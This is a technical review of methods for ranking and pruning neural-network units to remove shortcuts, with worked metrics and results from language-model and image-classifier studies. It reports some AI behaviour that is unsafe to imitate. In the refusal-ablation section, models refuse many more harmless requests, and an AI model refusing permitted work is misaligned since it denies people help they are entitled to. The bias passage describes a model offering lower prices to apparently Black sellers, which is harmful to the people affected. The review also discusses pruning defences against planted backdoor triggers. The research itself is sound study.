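Class selectivity does not distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. In the ISIC training set of Le and colleagues, a unit with an activation of 1 on images with a patch and 0 on all others would have a mean activation of 0.47 on benign images and 0 on malignant ones, none of which contain a patch. Its selectivity index would be 1, the highest possible. A useful lesion unit that is active on 80% of benign lesions and 20% of malignant ones would have an index of only 0.6.

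One also cannot assume that the correlations hold for artifacts. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results may not apply to it. Training forces the last layers to separate the classes, so class-selective units there are likely to be useful, but it doesn't force the network to use everything it can detect about a patch. However, Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones. Edge orientation, like the colour of a patch, is a simple visual feature, so this result may be the closer comparison.

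The need to measure the effect where the feature is present does carry over. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposes a test for feature-selective units: if they matter, removing them should lower accuracy on images that contain the feature, and by more for more selective units. For a shortcut, the test should measure the drop in $R$, the output's response to the patch, instead of the drop in accuracy. Removing a patch detector that favours benign makes the classifier less likely to label any image with a patch as benign. Accuracy should therefore fall on benign images with a patch and rise on malignant ones, and the two changes could cancel in an average.

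The same proposal also compares removing single units with removing a combination of units that represents the feature. If removing the combination reduces $R$ much more than removing the best single units, the network spreads information about the patch over many units, and a better ranking of single units would not help much.

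## Which criterion does best when several are tested on the same network?

Most of the studies so far tested only one ranking, each on a different network, so their results aren't directly comparable. A short literature search found no study that ranked the units of one image classifier by two or more of the three criteria and then removed them to see which ranking had found the artifact. The closest substitutes are a comparison of seven rankings in language models and several less direct tests in image classifiers.

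### What a fair test would look like

For the ISIC patches, a fair test would rank the units on one set of images and measure the effect of removing them on another. The second set has to contain pairs of images with and without a patch, to measure $R$, the output's response to the patch. Tuning a cut-off requires a third set. All the criteria should rank the units using the same images, or one may do better only because it had better data.

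*Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing and testing units on the same data can make pruning look more effective than it is. The language model they studied, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, recommended lower prices when a seller's name suggested that the seller was Black. They scored neurons by activation times weight and removed those that ranked high for these names but not for names associated with white people. Before pruning, the average gap in price was −0.59 standard deviations. It became +0.07 when they chose the neurons on the same prompts that they tested, −0.20 when they used prompts about other products, and −0.37 when they used other situations, such as financial decisions. Pruning may have had less effect in the last two cases partly because it removed fewer neurons, only those that nine different prompts had in common.

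The test itself removes units from the top of each ranking and plots how much of $R$ remains. With a good ranking, the curve falls quickly. A second curve, for units removed from the bottom, should stay high for as long as possible. The average gap between the two curves summarises the result:

$$G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{R_{-\text{bottom }k} - R_{-\text{top }k}}{R}$$

For units A to D in the earlier example, with $K = 3$, the gap is 0.73 for contrastive attribution, 0.24 for activation contrast, 0.07 for plain attribution and −0.07 for mask overlap. A random order would give an average gap of zero. In the penultimate layer, the units' contributions are additive, so the top curve determines the bottom one. In earlier layers, the bottom curve adds information because it can reveal redundant units that look unimportant when considered one at a time.

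One can also compare the rankings with each other, but a rank correlation can be high even when the top units differ. Suppose two rankings of 512 units are identical except that the top five units in one swap places with the units ranked 256 to 260. Their Spearman correlation is 0.97, but pruning the top five units would remove a completely different set under each ranking. The *Jaccard index* of the top five units, which divides the number of units in both lists by the number in either, is zero. Longer lists overlap more by chance. If each list contains a share $q$ of all units, two random lists have an index of about $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.5% for the top 1% and 18% for the top 30%.

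Each result needs matched random controls, with the same number of units from each layer and enough draws to show how much they vary. It also helps to replace activations both with zero and with their mean, and the score should match the replacement. Gradient times activation is suited to zeroing. For mean replacement, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses the following score in a vision transformer:

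$$\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_i}\,(a_i - \bar a_i)\right|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the unit's mean activation. A unit with a constant activation scores zero here, but may score high on gradient times activation.

Finally, the original head has to stay in place until the measurements are complete, unlike in DEAR.

### Seven rankings in five language models

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, ran a test with many of these features on language models. Their units are rows of weight matrices. Each row produces one output of a linear layer, so setting its weights and bias to zero silences that output. They put all the rows of a model, 1,376,256 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, into a single list and ordered it in seven ways:

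- *Random* assigns arbitrary scores.
- *Magnitude* averages the absolute weights in the row.
- *Wanda* multiplies each absolute weight by the typical size of its input and adds up the products.
- *Mean activation* averages the absolute size of the row's output.
- *LRP* propagates relevance back from the loss on the next word.
- *Integrated gradients* uses 16 steps from a zero baseline.
- *Consensus* averages a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients.

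The five scores that need data came from 128 short passages of text. Eswar and colleagues then zeroed the lowest-ranked or highest-ranked rows in steps of 5%, without retraining, and measured *perplexity* on 256 other passages:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token $w_t$ (a word or part of one) after reading the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6 before any rows are removed. Its vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity above about 128,000 is worse than giving every token the same probability.

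The table shows the effect of removing 30% of this model's rows. Accuracy is averaged over eight question-answering and language tasks, and was 0.671 before the removal.

| Ranking | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed | Accuracy, lowest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 0.316 |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.308 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.285 |
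| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.299 |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 0.292 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 0.383 |
| Consensus | 66 | 1,540,000 | 0.392 |

The attribution scores were much better at finding rows the model could do without. But even when rows were pruned by the consensus ranking, perplexity rose sixfold and the model lost much of its accuracy. Pruning by LRP resulted in far lower perplexity than pruning by mean activation, but accuracy on the tasks was no better. Both methods damaged the model so badly that it did no better than after random removal.

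Mean activation did about as well as attribution at the top of the ranking, which matters for shortcuts because one prunes them from the top. Removing the highest-ranked 5% of rows raised perplexity to 715,000 for mean activation, 653,000 for integrated gradients and 611,000 for LRP. Removing the lowest-ranked 5% gave perplexities of 4,175, 13 and 71, respectively. However, removing any of the three top sets ruined the model, so the test can't show which method ranked the most important rows first. Finding that out would require removing far fewer rows.

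Eswar and colleagues score each ranking by the perplexity after removing its highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity after removing its lowest-ranked rows. LRP scores best at 30% pruning, with a gap about six times that of integrated gradients. But almost all of that gap comes from comparing models that are already worse than a blind guess. Dividing the two perplexities instead puts LRP third, with a ratio of about 23,000 for consensus, 14,000 for integrated gradients, 10,000 for LRP and 7 for mean activation.

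Attribution also has an advantage at the bottom of the ranking in the other models, but these results don't show which kind of attribution is best. The table gives perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked 30%.

| Model | Unedited | Mean activation | LRP | Integrated gradients | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 93,828 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 89,751 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
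| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 139,874 | 830 | 98 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 65,900 | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 188,000,000 | 514 | 135 | 141 |

LRP beats integrated gradients in the two smallest models and loses in the other three. Mean activation sometimes identifies the least important rows correctly. In Gemma, removing the 5% of rows it ranked lowest left perplexity at 19.0.

### How much comes from choosing the right layers?

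A criterion that ranks units from all layers together can do well just by removing few units from the layers that matter most. To check this, Eswar and colleagues removed random rows from LLaMA-3.1-8B, taking the same number from each layer as pruning by LRP or integrated gradients had.

For integrated gradients, removing the random rows gave a perplexity of 1,301, while removing the rows it ranked lowest gave 98, so its choice of rows within layers helped. For LRP, the random rows gave 459 and its own rows gave 830, so its choices within layers were worse than random. The paper compares both controls with the consensus ranking's 66 and concludes that the choice of layers does not explain the result. That holds for consensus and integrated gradients, but LRP's large advantage over a fully random order seems to come from how it spreads the removals across layers.

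Much of the success of integrated gradients also comes from the layers it selects. Log perplexity is 13.5 for a fully random order, 7.2 for random rows in those layers, and 4.6 for the rows integrated gradients selected, so the choice of layers accounts for about 70% of the improvement.

Mean activation may have failed for a related reason. If some layers have smaller activations than others, ranking all rows in a single list will put most of those layers' rows at the bottom, and removing the bottom 30% could disable those layers. Ranking rows within each layer would test this. Ranking only the penultimate units of an image classifier would avoid the problem, so mean activation's poor result here doesn't show that an activation score would do as badly on those units.

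The random order also shows why a control needs many draws. Removing 5% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows gave a perplexity of 5,647 at one end of the list and 101 at the other, even though the rows at both ends were random and Eswar and colleagues averaged the results over three lists. A few critical rows in one set could cause such a difference.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

Researchers sometimes trust a ranking because it is the same across samples. To test whether they should, Eswar and colleagues computed each score on 8 passages and again on 128. The table compares the two rankings for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

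| Ranking | Spearman correlation | Jaccard index of the lowest 30% | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.981 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.934 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.756 | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.727 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.635 | 830 |

Wanda and mean activation gave the most stable rankings but did the most damage. Wanda uses fixed weights and the typical size of the inputs, which hardly changes from one sample to the next. Mean activation is an average, which also settles quickly. Attribution varies more because it depends on the model's output for each passage. A stable score has little sampling noise, but it may not measure the right thing.

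The same can happen with activation contrast. In the Waterbirds example, contrast ranked a waterbird detector above a water detector. Almost any large random sample of the training images would reproduce this error, so the ranking would look very reliable.

### What carries over to activation contrast?

Mean activation and activation contrast can rank the same unit very differently. A unit with an activation of 5 on every image has a high mean but zero contrast. A patch detector that is active on few images may have a low mean but a large contrast. We therefore can't tell from the figures for mean activation how well contrast would do.

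However, both scores ignore how later layers use a unit's output. Achtibat and colleagues point out that a high activation has no relevance if it only feeds a later unit that stays inactive. For one strongly activating neuron, they found a correlation of 0.547 between activation and relevance, so high activation made high relevance more likely but did not guarantee it.

Eswar and colleagues also ran a behavioural test that is closer to the search for a shortcut. They tried to make chat models refuse harmful requests more often by zeroing rows that promoted compliance, which they chose using a form of contrastive attribution. For each pair of a harmful request and a similar harmless one, they used attribution to explain the difference between the logits for words that typically open a refusal and words that typically open a compliant answer. They scored rows by how much more they promoted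 compliance on the harmful request than on the harmless one, with a penalty for rows that the model needed for ordinary text.

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows selected by each of the three attribution rankings raised the refusal rate to between 82% and 95% in two of five categories of harmful request, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Zeroing the rows with the highest mean activation reduced refusals in every category, in one case from 49% to 12%. In all five categories, zeroing the rows selected by LRP produced refusal rates 46 to 77 percentage points higher than zeroing random rows, again matched by layer. The choice of rows within layers therefore clearly mattered here, unlike in the test of LRP on ordinary text. However, refusals also rose on a harder set of harmless requests, from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

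This is still not a fair comparison of attribution with activation, because the attribution scores used the difference between harmful and harmless requests and mean activation did not. Subtracting each row's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean on harmful ones would include that difference, making the score an activation contrast. Eswar and colleagues mention studies that come closer to a fair comparison by testing rules for selecting sparse-autoencoder features involved in refusal. The rules include activation difference and attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate a feature's effect.

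### A direct test of contrast in language models

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested activation contrast in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They borrowed the method from neuroscience, where researchers locate a brain region by comparing its activity during two tasks. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compared activations on ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they compared activations on 100 arithmetic problems with large numbers and 100 easier ones.

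They ranked the outputs of each transformer block by t-value, using the formula given earlier for patches. They zeroed the top 1%, the bottom 1% or a random 1% of the units in 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 15 random draws per model. They then measured accuracy on three tests of reasoning about beliefs and three of mathematical or visual reasoning.

Removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing the others on any test. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top or random ones. The mathematics units also weren't specific to mathematics, because removing them lowered accuracy on all three belief tests more than removing the units selected for beliefs did.

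These results are evidence against ranking by t-value, but several features of the test weaken that evidence. The bottom units are those with the lowest signed t-values, so they may respond strongly to the comparison task, although the paper assumes they are uninvolved. For mathematics, that task is easy arithmetic, so it is unsurprising that these units matter on MATH. Units with t-values near zero would be a better control.

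The contrast between hard and easy problems also cancels out any unit that the model uses equally for both, so a unit could be essential for arithmetic and still have a t-value of zero. Accuracy on MATH therefore tests something that the score was not designed to find. The equivalent mistake with patches would be to look for patch units and then judge them by accuracy on lesions without patches.

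Noise may be a problem for the belief units. With ten stories of each kind, about 1% of unrelated units will have a t-value above 2.5 by chance, and the researchers selected the top 1%. If only a few units respond to false beliefs, most of the selected units could be there by chance. More stories would help, as Jamaa and colleagues suggest.

Antverg and Belinkov's result was more favourable to contrast, but neither study compared contrast with attribution on the same model.

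### Different units can produce the same behaviour

In Eswar and colleagues' behavioural test, LRP and integrated gradients both increased refusals, but they selected mostly different rows. The Jaccard index of their top 1% was between 3% and 6% in every model and category, well above the 0.5% expected by chance. This means that about 6% to 11% of the rows in one list also appeared in the other.

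Two rankings that overlap little may therefore both be correct, but either may have missed units that matter. Zeroing any one of several sets of rows may be enough to make a model refuse. Removing a shortcut is harder, because pruning one of several redundant sets would leave the others in place. A test on patches should therefore also measure the effect of pruning the top units from both rankings together. If this removes much more of $R$ than pruning either set alone, each ranking has missed something.

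Neither LRP nor integrated gradients was consistently better at this task. Integrated gradients produced more refusals in nine of ten cases in the two smaller LLaMA models, but each method did better in half the cases in the two 8B models. Eswar and colleagues attribute this to the two methods favouring different layers and the models computing refusal in different places.

Agreement between the methods may help in deciding which units to keep or remove. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed only the rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B that both methods placed in their lowest 30%, perplexity was 10.7, almost the same as before. However, the two lists share fewer rows than either contains, so part of this result comes from removing less.

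### Planted triggers in image classifiers

The closest tests in image classifiers involve backdoors, where the shortcut is a trigger that an attacker has planted. Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, ranked units by how much they contributed to the attack's success. They approximated each unit's Shapley value by removing units in many random orders and averaging how much the success rate fell when that unit was removed. Removing a redundant unit can lower the success rate in orders where its partner is already gone, so the method can find units that single ablation misses.

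To reduce computation, the method stops working through an ordering of the units once the attack's success rate falls below a threshold such as 20%, and it uses more of the remaining computation on units that already score high. The repair takes several minutes. On a dataset of traffic signs, pruning about 1% of the units cut the attack's success rate to 0.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.1%.

Guan and colleagues compare this with Fine Pruning, an older method that removes the units least active on clean images, on the assumption that trigger detectors are inactive there. They cite it as pruning 70% of all units. This large difference does not settle whether attribution is better than contrast, because Fine Pruning uses only clean images, whereas the Shapley method also uses a reconstruction of the trigger. Both methods include fine-tuning after pruning. The Shapley score is also computed from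 ablations, so it has a built-in advantage in a test that measures the effect of ablation.

Activation contrast seems to be informative in backdoored networks. In *UNIT* (2024), neurons that the researchers held responsible for a backdoor were much more active on 1,000 images with the trigger than on 1,000 clean ones. The units that matter may therefore have large contrasts, but other units may have them too.

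The way activations are summarised may also matter. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compared several summaries of neuron activations on images with and without a trigger. The maximum activation differed most between the two sets, and the paper based its pruning on it. This makes sense for a small artifact. If a patch raises the activation in one cell of a 7 × 7 grid from 0 to 5, the channel's average rises by only 0.1, while its maximum rises by 5. But if the network averages each grid before the head, the head receives only the average, so a contrast based on the maximum could overstate the unit's effect on the output.

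Planted triggers are probably easier to prune away than natural artifacts. An attacker trains the network to respond to one fixed or deliberately constructed pattern, while calibration patches vary in colour, size and position. A method that disables a trigger by pruning 1% of the units may have to prune many more to stop the network from relying on patches.

### Removing units from both ends in an image classifier

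*Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations* (2022) tested attribution as a pruning criterion in an image classifier. The researchers discarded units that were never active on the training images, which left 3,894. Accuracy fell quickly when they pruned the units with the highest attribution first, and much more slowly when they pruned at random or started with the lowest. Pruning the 400 units that contributed most to the class "drill hole" reduced accuracy on that class to zero and left the other classes unaffected.

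The damage was confined to the chosen class, which is better evidence that attribution finds the right units than a fall in overall accuracy would be. But 400 units are about a tenth of the network, and the target was a class rather than a shortcut. In a similar test with patches, pruning would need to reduce $R$ while leaving the response to lesions unchanged.

By the end of the experiment, after heavy pruning, the network labelled every image "close-up rock", so accuracy was zero for every other class. Its accuracy on "close-up rock" was misleading, because the network had not kept the units that detect rock.

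### Gradient and magnitude on Waterbirds

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared two selection rules on a dataset with a natural shortcut. The researchers looked for units that memorise individual training images from the minority groups, the birds on mismatched backgrounds, rather than units that detect backgrounds. They ranked all the channels of a ResNet-50 either by the size of the loss gradient with respect to a channel's weights, computed for each group, or by the size of the weights themselves. Then they set one, two or three of the top channels to zero.

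These two rules can fail in opposite ways. *SInGE* (2022) explains that a neuron with small weights may still have a large gradient, so the output is sensitive to it, while a neuron with a small gradient may contribute a lot through its large weights. In You and colleagues' network, the top 0.01% of channels by one rule tended to fall within the top 5% by the other. Despite this partial agreement, the two rules could still prune different channels, because the top 5% contains 500 times as many.

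With the gradient rule, training accuracy shifted by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups and by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. You and colleagues take this as a sign that a few channels memorise minority images. But the minority groups are small, and a shift of 11.96 points corresponds to 22 of 184 landbirds on water. Before pruning, the network correctly classified 48% of the images in one minority group and 70% in the other, compared with more than 97% in both majority groups. Many minority images were therefore probably close to the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance could change the prediction.

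A matched random control would show whether changing other channels has the same effect. You et al. also replaced the selected channels' weights with random values and added noise to them, and the minority groups again shifted more. But these tests changed the same channels, so they can't replace that control.

The test results are evidence against treating these channels as background detectors. Removing the top three channels by weight size changed accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points on training images but 0.3 points on test images. Removing an important background detector should affect new images as well. But for landbirds on water, the change was 1.6 points on training images and 2.2 on test images, so the evidence for memorisation comes largely from the other minority group, waterbirds on land, which has only 56 training images.

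The researchers then used both rules in further training. In each epoch, they made a copy of the network without the top 0.01% of units and trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Network and dataset | Standard training | Units chosen by gradient | Units chosen by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
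| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2 | 56.7 | 52.8 |

Choosing units by weight size worked better on Waterbirds, and choosing them by gradient worked better on CelebA. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 5.7 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The training also changes the whole network and gives more influence to images on which the two copies disagree. Repeating the training with randomly chosen units would show how much of the gain depends on either ranking.
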